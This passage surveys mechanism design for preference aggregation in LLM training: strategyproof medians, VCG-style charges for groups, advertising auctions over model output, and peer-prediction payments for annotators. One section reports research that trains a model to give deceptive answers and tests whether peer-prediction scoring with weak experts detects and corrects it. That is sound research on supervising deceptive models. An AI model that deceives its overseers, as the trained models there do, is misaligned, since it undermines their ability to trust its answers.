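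Economists have studied a similar problem, in which voters' ideal points lie in a space that is not a box. Barberà, Massó and Serizawa (1998), in *Strategy-Proof Voting on Compact Ranges*, found that the strategyproof rules are still generalised medians, but only those that satisfy the intersection property.

Ordinary RLHF also breaks the assumption by using a KL penalty, which the algorithm lacks. Suppose the starting model gives formal answers (+1) and informal ones (−1) equally often. Training with a combined weight of μ then gives an average formality of tanh(μ/β), so the size of the median matters as well as its sign. With β = 1 and honest weights of −1, 0.2 and 1, average formality is 0.20. If the middle annotator pretends to have a weight of 1, it rises to 0.76, which increases that annotator's reward by 0.11 if they care only about the answers and not the penalty. With β = 0.1, the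 same lie gains them less than 0.01, because honest weights already make the model almost fully formal.

The theorem applies only to an approximation of people's preferences if the features leave out something people care about, if training changes the representation the features come from, or if annotators' answers do not follow the Bradley–Terry model.

### Later work

The query-by-query votes that Wojtowicz and colleagues propose avoid the box assumption. The average features a model can reach are a sum of separate contributions, one from each query, so people can settle each query by its own vote even when features are tied together. In the example above, the annotators would vote between a and b, and a would win two to one. But this approach takes people's weights as given, so it doesn't deal with the estimation errors that make the pessimistic median only approximately strategyproof.

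They also prove that pooled training is strategyproof if annotators answer without noise, the training queries match those in use, and the model answers by sampling from the fitted probabilities. This is because each answer only shifts the model slightly towards the output that the annotator chose. The result seems to contradict the finding that ordinary RLHF rewards lying, but it no longer applies if the developer trains the model to favour the highest reward, as in the three-group example. It also fails if honest answers are noisy, since annotators can then gain by answering more decisively than they feel.

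Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted weights on 15 features for 2,387 people who had compared language-model responses, and did the same for choices about kidney allocation, food donations and trolley problems. In these four datasets, random dictatorship lost only a limited share of the achievable welfare, though in theory it can lose almost all of it when a few people care strongly about something that most people mildly oppose. On the language-model data, some people still ended up worse off than if the model had chosen at random. The experiment compared rules using the preferences people had reported, and did not test whether anyone would lie.

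Fitting each person separately also gives inaccurate results when each person makes few comparisons. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) proves that a method that fits each user separately and then averages the results needs on the order of 1/ε² comparisons per user to reach an accuracy of ε. Suppose every user's true reward difference between two outputs is 1, fits must lie between −1 and 1, and each user compares the outputs once. Then 73% of the fits are 1 and the rest are −1, so the average is 0.46, however many users take part. The median would be 1, but it would also be 1 if the true difference were only 0.1.

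The March 2025 version of the paper by Kleine Buening and colleagues contains no experiments, so it does not measure how much an annotator can gain by lying when the pessimistic median is used. *Solidago* (2022, since updated) describes a related system that, since September 2023, has turned more than 190,000 comparisons by over 10,000 users of the Tournesol platform into scores for YouTube videos. Its developers simulated how the scores deteriorate as the share of untrustworthy users grows, which tests resistance to bad data but not whether honesty is in a user's interest. Other work gives annotators a direct reason to be honest. In *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026), for example, truthful workers earn more influence or more money over time.

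## Charging groups for their influence on the model

The median limits exaggeration by ignoring how strongly people feel, but a developer who can charge for influence can keep that information. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a provider that trains one shared model for several groups, such as the departments of a company or the hospitals of a city. Each group reports a reward model and its number of members. The provider trains the shared model to maximize total reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and charges each group for the loss it causes the others.

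### Why groups exaggerate when influence is free

Group i has w_i members who all share the reward model r_i. Write v_i for the average reward, under r_i, of the outputs that a model produces. The provider maximises

Σ w_i v_i − (penalty for moving away from the starting model).

The penalty can be the KL penalty or one of a family of similar divergences. Rewards cannot be negative, and each group's favourite output gets a reward of 1. (Sun and colleagues also consider rewards that sum to 1 over all outputs, with much the same results.)

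Suppose there are two outputs, the starting model produces each half the time, and the KL penalty has weight β = 0.5. Groups A and B have one member each. A's member values the outputs at 1 and 0.5, and B's values them at 0 and 1. The total rewards are 1 and 1.5, so the new probabilities are in the ratio e² to e³, and the trained model produces the first output 27% of the time. The expected value is 0.634 for A and 0.731 for B.

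If A reports 1 and 0 instead, the totals are equal and the model produces each output half the time. This is worth 0.750 to A and only 0.500 to B. A therefore benefits from lying when there are no payments.

Sun and colleagues prove that such a lie exists for any group that does not rate all outputs equally and gives even its least favourite output a reward above zero. The group understates its reward for that output. With a KL penalty, this lowers the output's probability and raises the probability of every other output by the same factor. The lie therefore helps the group no matter what the other groups report, because it only moves probability away from the output the group likes least.

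A group whose lowest reward is already zero can't do this, but it can usually exaggerate its other rewards. With a KL penalty, the condition that Sun and colleagues derive means that a group gains by slightly overstating its reward for any output it likes better than the model's average output and slightly understating its reward for any it likes less. Group B can't lie this way because its rewards are already at the two ends of the scale, but it could still claim to have more members.

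### What each group pays

To set A's charge, the provider works out which model it would have trained for B alone. That model produces B's favourite 88% of the time. B's value minus the penalty would be 0.881 − 0.164 = 0.717, compared with 0.731 − 0.055 = 0.676 when A takes part. The charge is the difference, 0.041, which leaves A with 0.593.

In general, group i pays

(the others' best total without i) − (the others' total under the actual model),

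where both totals include the penalty. Economists call this kind of charge a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payment, after the three economists who developed it. In its standard form, it counts only the participants' values. The version that also counts a term belonging to nobody, like the penalty here, is the affine maximiser payment.

| A's report | Chance of first output | Value to A | Charge | Net |
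|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0.5 (the truth) | 27% | 0.634 | 0.041 | 0.593 |
| 1 and 0 | 50% | 0.750 | 0.217 | 0.533 |
| 1 and 0.5, claiming two members | 50% | 0.750 | 0.217 | 0.533 |
| 1 and 1 | 12% | 0.560 | 0 | 0.560 |

To see why no lie can help, subtract the charge from A's value. A's net is

[A's true value + B's reported value − penalty] − [B's best total without A].

A's report does not affect the second bracket. When A tells the truth, the provider maximises the first bracket, so a lie cannot raise it. In the example, reporting 1 and 0 lowers the first bracket from 1.310 to 1.250, and A's net falls by the same 0.060.

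The argument holds whatever B reports, so the mechanism is strategyproof. It is also detail-free. An honest group never does worse than it would by staying out and using the model the others would have trained. For A, staying out would be worth 0.560, the same as reporting 1 and 1, because a group that reports indifference has no influence and pays nothing.

This protects against lies by one group, but not by several groups together. Suppose a third group, C, has the same values as A. If everybody is honest, A and C each net 0.690. If both report 1 and 0 and claim ten members, the model produces the first output almost every time, and A and C each pay almost nothing. The provider calculates A's charge from what C reports, and C appears to want this model so much that A's influence seems to harm nobody. A and C each net about 1, and B gets almost nothing.

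### How much freedom the provider has

Sun and colleagues show that a provider has very little freedom to choose a simpler payment scheme, such as a fixed price per member, if honesty is to remain a dominant strategy. Their result covers every training rule of this kind under which small changes in the reports cause only small changes in the model, as they do with a KL penalty. For such a rule, any two payment schemes that make honesty dominant can differ only by an amount that the group's own report does not affect.

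A group must not gain by imitating a second group with slightly different rewards, and the second group must not gain by imitating the first. These two conditions set an upper and a lower limit on the difference between the two groups' charges. The gap between the limits is roughly the change in rewards times the change in the model, and both changes are small. If we go from any reward model to any other in a thousand small steps, these gaps add up to very little, so the total difference in charges is almost fixed.

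A group's size is a whole number, so it can't change gradually from one member to two. But a group that rates all outputs equally has no influence at any size, so a path between two sizes can pass through a report of equal ratings.

The provider can still add to each group's charge an amount that depends only on the other groups' reports. If the provider never wants to pay a group, that amount can't be negative. If no honest group may end up worse off than with no model, the amount must sometimes be close to zero. For example, a group may want an output that the starting model almost never produces, while the other groups want the opposite. That group gets almost no value from the model, so any noticeable extra fee would leave it worse off.

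The charges are a poor way to share the cost of training, which is one of Sun and colleagues' aims. In the example, A pays 0.041 and B pays 0.231, whatever the training costs. Groups pay even when they agree. If A had the same values as B, each would pay 0.036, because together they would pull the model further from its starting point than either would alone.

### Putting a price on reward

All of this assumes that the provider charges in the same units in which groups value the model. Every group's favourite output scores 1, so the reward model can't show how much each group would pay for its favourite.

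Suppose one unit of reward is worth $10 to A, but the provider charges $1 per unit. If A reports honestly, it gets $6.34 of value and pays $0.04, for a net gain of $6.30. If it reports 1 and 0, it gets $7.50 and pays $0.22, for a net gain of $7.28. A gains from this lie whenever a unit is worth more than about $1.52 to it.

A can do even better by reporting its true rewards and claiming ten members, leaving it with $8.94. The mechanism treats one member who would pay $10 the same as ten who would pay $1 each. The reported size then measures willingness to pay rather than the number of people. In a model shared by hospitals, a rich hospital would have more influence than a poor one with the same number of patients.

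### When the rewards are slightly wrong

The provider may not train on exactly the rewards that groups report. For example, it might estimate a group's average reward from a sample of outputs. Sun and colleagues prove that if the reward used for every output is within ε of the reported one, a group of size w can gain at most 2wε by lying about its rewards. (Here ε is an error in rewards, and 2wε is the possible gain from misreporting.)

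The proof uses the expression for A's net. Errors of up to ε can make the chosen model look better for the group than it is, and the best model look worse than it is, by at most wε each. An honest group therefore ends up within 2wε of the best result any report could have brought it.

In the example, with ε = 0.05 and w = 1, the ceiling is 0.10. Telling the truth beats lying by only 0.060, which is below the ceiling, so the theorem does not rule out a gain from lying.

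A direct calculation does rule out a gain from the lie. Even if errors of up to 0.05 in A's rewards hurt honesty and help the lie as much as possible, A still nets 0.591 by telling the truth and 0.556 by lying. The theorem is loose here because it covers every kind of penalty, including some under which a tiny change in rewards can change the model abruptly. With a KL penalty, a small error moves the model only slightly away from its optimum, where the objective is nearly flat. The same reasoning then gives a ceiling of w²ε²/(2β), or 0.0025 in the example, which is lower than 2wε whenever wε is less than 4β.

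Both ceilings apply to noise that enters after a group has reported, so they do not help a group that is wrong about its own preferences. Suppose A's true values are 1 and 0.5, but A has fitted its reward model to too few comparisons and believes they are 1 and 0. It will honestly report 1 and 0, pay 0.217 and end up with 0.533 instead of 0.593. The payments give A a reason to report what it believes, but the provider cannot tell that the belief is false.

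A group whose members disagree can make the same mistake as the developer of the Pell Grant chatbot if it fits one reward model to all their comparisons. It can then honestly report rewards that do not match its members' average utility.

The theorem also assumes that training finds the best model for the rewards it uses. If training falls short of the best total, a group may be able to gain up to the size of the shortfall by lying. This matters more when there are many groups, because the shortfall is in the total across all of them. With 100 groups of ten members each, the total can be as high as 1,000, so a 1% shortfall could be as large as 10, which is everything one group has at stake.

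### Experiments with Llama-2

In the experiments that Sun and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2025, the provider fine-tuned Llama-2 7B, a language model Meta released in 2023, on two tasks. The first was to write helpful replies, where one group cared about harmlessness and the other about humour. The second was to summarise Reddit posts, where one group cared about quality and the other about faithfulness to the post. The groups' sizes were 3 and 7, 5 and 5, or 7 and 3.

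Training a new model for every possible report would have taken too much compute. The researchers instead trained one model for each reward model, blended the models' weights in various proportions, and let the provider choose the best blend.

The tests covered two kinds of lie. A group could exaggerate its size, or it could shift its reported rewards away from the other group's, which requires knowing something about that group. Both kinds could get a group a model it valued more, but after the group paid its charge, none of the lies tested left it better off than honesty.

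The second finding adds little to the proof, which already guaranteed that honesty would be best because the provider picked the best blend from a fixed list. The experiment does show that, with real reward models, a group can gain from simple lies when it isn't charged for influence. The researchers simulated both groups, so it remains unclear whether real organisations would tell such lies.

In a further simulation, three groups with 4, 5 and 3 members cared about helpfulness, harmlessness and humour respectively. When the first group claimed twice its true size, the value it got rose from 1.05 to 3.54, but its net value after the charge fell from 0.43 to −1.83. Total welfare fell by the same amount, 2.26. When the group claimed one and a half times its size, the provider chose the same blend as it did for the true size, so the group's net value did not change.

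The payments also do little to deter small lies. In simulations with five groups and ten outputs, Sun and colleagues had one group move a little of its reported reward from its least favourite output to its favourite. Doubling the smallest of these lies roughly doubled the group's gain without payments and roughly quadrupled its loss with them. A group therefore loses almost nothing from a very small exaggeration, though such an exaggeration also does little harm.

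### One more training run for each group

To calculate a group's charge, the provider needs to know how well it could have served only the other groups. With n groups, that requires n extra training runs whose models nobody will use. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts.

The first is to save copies of the model at intermediate stages of the main training run and replace the missing model with whichever copy is best for the other groups. This requires no extra training, and the charge is never negative if the final model is among the copies. But the copies depend on the group's own report, so a group might be able to lower its charge by lying. Sun and colleagues think this would be difficult in practice, but they do not prove it.

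The other shortcut is to train a model without the group but stop early. The group's report has no effect on this model, so honesty remains dominant, provided the main training run finds the optimum. But the charge can be negative. If the early-stopped model gave B a total of 0.65 instead of 0.717, A's charge would be 0.65 − 0.676, so the provider would have to pay A 0.026.

Groups also have to trust the provider's calculation. A provider that keeps the payments has a reason to overstate how much better it could have served everyone else.

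### Why the objective has to be a sum

Some developers would rather maximise the value of the worst-off group (max-min welfare) or the product of the groups' values (Nash welfare). The affine maximiser payment doesn't work for these objectives, because charging a group for its effect on the others makes its interest the same as the developer's only when each group's value is a separate term in a sum.

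Under max-min welfare, the charge that stopped group A from exaggerating can reward it for pretending to be content with either output. With the same groups A and B and no penalty, if both are honest, the model produces the first output a third of the time, which is worth 0.667 to each. Without A, B would have got 1, so A pays 0.333 and nets 0.333. If A claims to value both outputs at 1, the provider thinks only B needs help and always produces the second output. A then gets 0.5 and pays nothing.

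Some other payment might still work. The economist Jean-Charles Rochet proved that one exists if and only if the training rule satisfies cycle monotonicity. This condition means that when any set of possible types is arranged in a circle, the amounts by which each type prefers its own outcome to that of the type before it add up to at least zero. There are far too many circles to check one by one, and Sun and colleagues leave the search for a simpler test to future work.

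### Auctions over what a model writes

*Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2024) proposes an auction that charges advertisers for influence over a model's answers. Each advertiser has its own language model and submits a single number as a bid. The auction generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The probability of each token is the average of the advertisers' probabilities, weighted by their bids.

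Suppose advertiser 1's model gives the next word "Maui" a 90% probability, advertiser 2's gives it 10%, and both bid 1. The auction then produces "Maui" with 50% probability. If it does, advertiser 1 pays the lowest bid at which the same random draw would still have produced "Maui". For a draw that produces "Maui" only when its probability is at least 30%, that bid is one third.

This design assumes little about preferences. An advertiser only has to prefer one set of probabilities to another when each probability in the first set is closer to its own model's and errs in the same direction as the matching probability in the second. Dütting and colleagues show that a weighted average satisfies their conditions under this assumption, while averaging the logarithms of the probabilities does not. But they also assume the auctioneer knows each advertiser's real model, because they think it implausible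 that advertisers could gain by misreporting it.

Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024), in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*, object that the token auction is easy to manipulate if advertisers can submit false models. An advertiser could also pay for most of a sentence and then lose the word that would have been its brand name. Their own auction, MOSAIC, works with whole replies:

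1. A language model writes a number of candidate replies.
2. Each advertiser reports its reward for each reply.
3. The auction chooses a reply at random, favouring those with a high total reward and those that the ordinary model would be likely to write.

Soumalias and colleagues reject VCG payments because nobody can find the best model over all possible replies, and an approximate optimum can make lying profitable. Their mechanism, MOSAIC, avoids this problem by using Rochet's payment formula. MOSAIC chooses among a list of candidate replies with probabilities that exactly optimize a reward-minus-KL objective over that list. Honest reporting therefore remains a dominant strategy even if the list leaves out better replies. As the list grows, the result approaches that of the ideal fine-tuned model. Advertisers can still occasionally pay more than the chosen reply is worth to them.

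Later work gives up some of this protection to reduce computation. *LLM-Auction* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model to take the bids into account as it writes, so that it needs only one pass to produce a reply. An exactly truthful payment would take too much computation, so advertisers pay what they bid for each click, which gives those who maximise profit a reason to bid less than a click is worth to them. In a simulation in which a language model played the users, the method earned 60% more per query than MOSAIC, but bids were fixed, so advertisers could not respond to the prices.

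In *Data-Driven Mechanism Design*, Bergemann, Bojko and colleagues (2024) extend VCG payments to a case that Sun and colleagues leave out, where participants also know something that matters to everyone, such as what a user is looking for. They find that reports alone are not enough for an efficient outcome when this information has several dimensions, much as Jehiel and colleagues found for ex post incentive compatible rules. They solve this by making payments depend on data that arrive after the outcome, such as whether the user clicks.

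In *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2025) study participants who can compare options but can't put a value on them. The planner fits a Bradley–Terry model to each participant's answers and calculates VCG payments from the fitted values. The most that anyone can gain by answering dishonestly shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of comparisons per participant, so halving it takes about four times as many comparisons. Unlike the guarantee for the pessimistic median, this one covers people who flip individual answers. But it assumes that the planner knows how noisy each person's choices are, since that determines how a fitted reward translates into money. Landolt and colleagues test the method on a local electricity market, not a language model.

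### Who could be charged

The departments and hospitals that Sun and colleagues mention are plausible customers. They have budgets, they will use the model themselves, and there are few enough of them for the extra training runs to be affordable. But with so few of them, they could also collude by coordinating false reports.

So far, advertisers have mostly bought space next to a model's answer rather than influence over it, which Zhao and colleagues describe as current industry practice. When OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, it told users in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that ads do not influence the answers. An auction like MOSAIC would require a company to drop that promise.

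Charging the public would give more influence to people with more money, which defeats the purpose if the developer wants a model that represents everyone. Soumalias and colleagues limit their proposal to settings where charging people is reasonable.

Crowd workers expect to be paid, but this alone does not rule out charging them, because a developer could pay each annotator a fixed fee and deduct the charge from it. The fixed fee has no effect on anyone's incentives. A fee worth one unit of reward would always cover an honest annotator's charge, which is never more than the value they gain from taking part.

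The more serious obstacle is that many annotators will never use the model they help train. They gain nothing from influencing it, so if they were charged for influence, they would do best to avoid the charge by calling every comparison a tie.

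## Scoring annotators against one another

Annotators who will never use the model have no stake in its answers, but a developer can give them a stake by paying for their judgments. If nobody knows the right judgment, the developer can still compare one annotator's judgment with another's. Peer prediction is a family of rules that pay people according to how well their reports help predict what others report.

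### A payment for predicting a peer

Suppose two annotators judge whether a chatbot's answers are safe or risky. Each finds 20% of answers risky. If one finds an answer risky, the other agrees 40% of the time. If one finds it safe, the other finds it risky 15% of the time. Both annotators believe these figures, which make up their shared prior.

Simply paying for agreement would not work. Annotators who find an answer risky expect their peer to call it safe 60% of the time, so they would do better to call it safe too. A logarithmic score corrects for how common each report is. It pays

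log P(peer's report | own report) − log P(peer's report).

If both report "risky", each gets ln(0.4/0.2) = 0.69. If both report "safe", each gets 0.06, and if they differ, each loses 0.29. An annotator who finds an answer risky and expects an honest peer averages 0.10 by reporting "risky" and −0.08 by reporting "safe". One who finds it safe averages 0.01 by reporting "safe" and −0.14 by reporting "risky". Honesty is an equilibrium for any shared prior, because the average loss from a lie is a Kullback–Leibler divergence (the measure used in the KL penalty), which is never negative.

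Like Crémer and McLean's bets, the payment can fail when an annotator's beliefs differ from the designer's. An annotator who finds an answer risky expects to do better by saying so only if they think their peer has at least a 26% chance of agreeing. An annotator who thinks the chance is 20%, rightly or wrongly, expects to lose 0.09 by being honest and only 0.01 by reporting "safe".

Honest reporting is also not the only equilibrium. If everyone always reports "safe", each person gets 0.06, and anyone who reports "risky" loses 0.29. If everyone always reports "risky", which they can do without reading the answers, each person gets 0.69, about 25 times the average score for honest reporting.

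### Doing without a known prior

The designer in this example has to know how the annotators' judgments are related. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) note in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* that the first peer-prediction mechanism (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) also required this knowledge, so it was not detail-free. They describe two ways to avoid this drawback.

In the Bayesian Truth Serum, which Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004, people give their own answer and predict how common each answer will be. The payment favours answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. The designer doesn't need to know the participants' prior, but the method still assumes that they all share the same one.

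The other is to use many similar questions. Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh showed in 2013 how to do this for questions with two possible answers, and the Correlated Agreement mechanism (2016) extended the idea to questions with more than two. It pays 1 if two annotators agree on the same question and subtracts 1 if one annotator's answer to that question matches the other's answer to a different question. Annotators who always answer "safe" agree just as often on different questions as on the same one, so they earn nothing.

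The Peer Truth Serum, a related rule, pays for agreement but divides the payment by how common the answer is. The table below shows each rule's average payment in the example. The first two columns of figures are for an annotator who finds an answer risky and has an honest peer.

| Payment rule | Reports "risky" | Reports "safe" | Everyone honest | Everyone always "safe" | What the designer must know |
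|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 1.00 | Nothing |
| Logarithmic score | 0.10 | −0.08 | 0.03 | 0.06 | How judgments are related |
| Peer Truth Serum | 2.00 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.25 | How common each answer is |
| Correlated Agreement | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.08 | 0.00 | Which answers tend to go together |

With two possible answers, Correlated Agreement needs only a positive correlation between people's judgments, so an annotator who thinks the chance of agreement is 30% instead of 40% still does best by being honest. But annotators must regard the questions as interchangeable. Suppose an annotator spots a danger that others will probably miss, and puts the chance that a peer calls this answer risky at 15%, below the usual 20%. The annotator's expected score is then −0.05 for reporting the danger and 0.05 for hiding it, so the rule discourages the report that a developer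 would most like to have.

### Peer prediction between language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied the logarithmic score to language models. Each round has three roles. The source is the participant being scored, the target is another participant, and the expert is a separate model that predicts the target's answer, first without and then with the source's answer in view. If A_s and A_t are the answers of source s and target t, and Pr_j is the probability that expert j assigns, the source's score is the sum over all targets and experts of

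log Pr_j(A_t | A_s) − log Pr_j(A_t).

Experts can earn a logarithmic score for their predictions, which gives them a reason to state their real probabilities. Participants earn nothing for being targets, but each gives a single answer that serves in both roles, so they have no reason to answer differently as targets.

If all participants and experts share a prior, honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium pays anyone more on average. Participants therefore don't profit from all saying "risky", because the experts would already expect that answer and learn nothing from seeing the source give it. The calculation uses probabilities supplied by the experts, so it never uses the prior directly.

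Qiu and colleagues call the shared prior unrealistic and replace it with a weaker assumption, that everyone's prior is an independent draw from one population of priors. Two constants limit how varied those priors can be. I₀ is the most that one participant's answer can change the log-probability of another's under any single prior. L₀ is the most that two priors can differ in the log-probability of an answer. Their theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, honesty is an equilibrium up to a gain of ε if the number of participants and the number of experts are each at least

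(16(I₀ + L₀)/ε) × log((I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ),

where |A| is the number of possible answers. Suppose I₀ + L₀ = 4, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, and there are four possible answers. The requirement is 640 × ln(40 + 80), or about 3,060 participants and as many experts.

That figure may be too low. The proof refers to a condition with ε² in place of ε, which is the usual rate for the inequality it relies on, and making that change throughout raises the figure to about 39,500. Free text also needs far more people than multiple choice. If an answer can be any string of fewer than 1,024 standard keyboard characters, the original formula gives about 3.2 million people, even with the same I₀ + L₀. An ε of 0.1 is also large enough to allow the lie of always reporting "safe" in the safe-or-risky example, where honesty earns only 0.037 more.

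A larger crowd also doesn't extend the theorem's guarantee to each person with unusual beliefs, because the guarantee averages over the priors that a participant might have drawn. The annotator who put the chance of agreement at 20% gains by hiding a risk as long as the experts' average is 40%, whether there are ten experts or ten thousand.

In the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which reduced its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers, each with one high-scoring and one low-scoring answer, without using the correct answers. The only expert was a model with 135 million parameters. This second round of training recovered most of the lost accuracy. It recovered more than training on a model judge's ratings did, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

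The advantage over judges depends on the expert being weak. Judges did worse than chance at telling honest from deceptive answers when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked with a gap of more than 100 times. Qiu and colleagues explain that a strong expert can work out the answer alone, so the source adds little, while a weak one has to rely on the source and suffers more when it is misled. A further test measured the correlation between each method's scores and whether answers were correct:

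| Size of expert or judge (parameters) | Peer prediction | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

These correlations for single answers are weak. Averages by subject correlate more strongly with accuracy in mathematics (0.80) and biology (0.82), but barely in the humanities (0.02) and negatively in general knowledge (−0.56). Preference data is more like the humanities than mathematics.

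The method also needs enough honest participants. With four copies of one model and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once two copies were deceptive. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, honest answers still scored higher when two copies were deceptive, but results were mixed when three were.

All the participants were language models, not paid people. The researchers instructed or trained them to be honest or deceptive, and none chose a report to earn more money. The experiments show that the score can identify honest text and serve as a training signal, but they don't show whether it would make a human annotator honest. They also don't test the theorem about large crowds, because they used few participants and often only one expert.

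### Paying for comparisons

In 2024 Yiling Chen, Shi Feng and Fang-Yi Yu proposed a payment for pairwise comparisons that uses three annotators. The first compares outputs a and b, the second compares b with a third output, c, and the third compares a with c. If a is better than b, then c should beat b more often than it beats a. An annotator who says that a beats b therefore gains 1 if the second annotator says that c beats b, and loses 1 if the third says that c beats a. If c beats b 60% of the time and a 40% of the time, an honest report earns 0.2 on average and a false one loses 0.2.

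The designer does not need to know these percentages, but they must fit together in this way. They don't in the earlier example of three groups, where a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, because c beats b in 25% of comparisons and beats a in 60%. An annotator from group 1 who prefers a to b would lose 0.35 on average by reporting this truthfully, and would gain 0.35 by lying.

*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler payment for whole rankings. For each pair of outputs, an annotator gains 1 if a peer ranks the pair the same way and loses 1 otherwise. The earlier example showed that paying for agreement can reward people for hiding a minority view. Chen and colleagues avoid this by assuming that nobody has any reason to expect one output to be better than another before reading them, and that each annotator's judgment is more likely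 to match the true order of a pair than to reverse it.

Suppose one annotator is right about a pair 70% of the time and a peer 60% of the time. The peer agrees with the first annotator if both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54%. Since this is more than half, the first annotator expects a better score from reporting honestly, even though the peer is unreliable. The same argument applies to each pair separately, so the designer does not need to know how accurate anyone is.

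Now suppose annotators know that the longer output is better 90% of the time. An annotator who judges the shorter one better is then probably wrong, and the chance that the peer agrees falls to 44%. This annotator does better by ignoring their own judgment and choosing the longer output.

Several standard ranking models satisfy the conditions, including the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two outputs. The payment therefore works when disagreement is noise around one true order, which ordinary RLHF also assumes, but not when people know that they want different things. In the three-group example, with a random member of the population as the peer, the average payments are as follows.

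| Group | True ranking | Payment for the truth | Payment for reporting a, b, c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | b, c, a | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | c, a, b | 0.0 | 0.6 |

Annotators who care only about the payment would all report group 1's ranking. The Borda rule would then choose a instead of b, and the data would falsely show that the annotators all agree. In general, peer prediction can reward people for revealing evidence about a question they share, but a peer's answer doesn't measure anyone else's honesty when people are reporting their own preferences.

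Everyone could also earn the maximum by ranking the outputs in the order they appear. Chen and colleagues suggest showing each annotator the outputs in a different random order and rephrasing them, so that annotators have no common labels to coordinate on. They prove that annotators then earn at least as much on average by being honest as by following any other pattern of behaviour, and that the only other pattern that earns as much is for everyone to reverse their ranking. Annotators could still agree to prefer the longer output, however, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not cover coordination on cues unrelated to quality.

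The paper tests the payment on simulated rankings and on people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. The real rankings usually scored better than random ones, and a ranking's score fell as the researchers scrambled it further. But the people who ranked the sushi were not responding to this payment, so the test does not show how they would have ranked it to earn more.

### When twice the pay is not worth twice as much

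Most of these guarantees concern the average score, which is enough if each extra point is worth the same to an annotator, but not if the developer pays a bonus only above some threshold. Under the Peer Truth Serum in the safe-or-risky example, two annotators get the highest payment, 5 each, when they both report "risky". An honest annotator gets this payment for 8% of answers. An annotator who always reports "risky" gets it for 20%, although their average payment falls from 1.25 to 1. Someone who needs a payment of 5 to earn a bonus therefore does better by always reporting "risky" than by being honest.

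Zhang and colleagues look for scoring rules under which honesty gives annotators at least as high a chance as lying of reaching any given score. Honesty is then best for everyone who prefers a higher score to a lower one, however they value the difference. Any rule with bounded scores that makes honesty best on average can achieve this by turning the score into the probability of winning a fixed prize. But the lottery adds so much randomness to people's pay that the effect of extra care becomes hard to notice. Splitting the questions into batches and holding a lottery for each batch reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

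For questions with two possible answers, they also propose fixing in advance how often each answer must appear. Suppose the rule requires five "safe" and five "risky" labels, and an annotator reports "safe" eight times. The mechanism changes three of those eight labels to "risky" at random and then pays for agreement. Reporting the common answer more often no longer helps, because the total is fixed. The designer can require an even split without knowing how common each answer is. The guarantee still needs a positive correlation between people's judgments, and it fails when there are more than two answers.

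Chen and colleagues' payment also has this property for rankings, under the same assumptions as before. If annotators see different sets of outputs, the developer must score each annotator against one randomly chosen peer. Adding up scores from several peers could make honest annotators more likely to receive the lowest payment, since some peers are more accurate than others.

### Test questions, expert checks and repeats

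A developer can avoid comparing annotators with each other by mixing in test questions with known answers. Annotators who cannot tell which questions are tests have to answer every question carefully. But the developer must know the right answers, and nobody knows the right answer when the question is which of two poems is better. Test questions therefore tend to be about facts, so an annotator who wants to change a model's political answers can get every test question right and still lie about politics.

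*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies two alternatives that don't need a known answer: having an expert label some of the same pairs, and asking annotators the same question twice. In its model, an annotator judges each pair carefully with probability η and otherwise tosses a coin. The chance of agreement is (1 + cη)/2, where c measures how informative the check is.

For an expert check, c depends on how often careful people agree with one another. Suppose that for each pair of outputs, 70% of careful people, experts included, would choose the same one. A careful annotator then agrees with the expert only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for someone tossing a coin, so c is 0.16. If careful annotators repeat their own answer 95% of the time, c for repeated questions is 0.9. To distinguish an annotator who is always careful from one who is careful 80% of the time,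 with a 5% chance of mistaking either one for the other, the developer would need more than 10,000 expert checks but only about 110 repeats.

Real data are less extreme, but in three of the four preference datasets that Liu and colleagues examined, even the best possible test would need between 100 and 500 expert-checked pairs per annotator. They point out that a company able to afford that many checks every week could have the experts do the annotation instead.

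However, repeats measure only consistency, which careless or dishonest annotators can also achieve. Someone who always chooses the longer output will give the same answer both times and score 100%, more than the careful annotator's 95%, so a bonus for consistency could encourage rules of thumb. The model leaves out this case because it assumes that annotators who aren't careful choose at random. The bonus also wouldn't stop group 1 from submitting the same false ranking twice.

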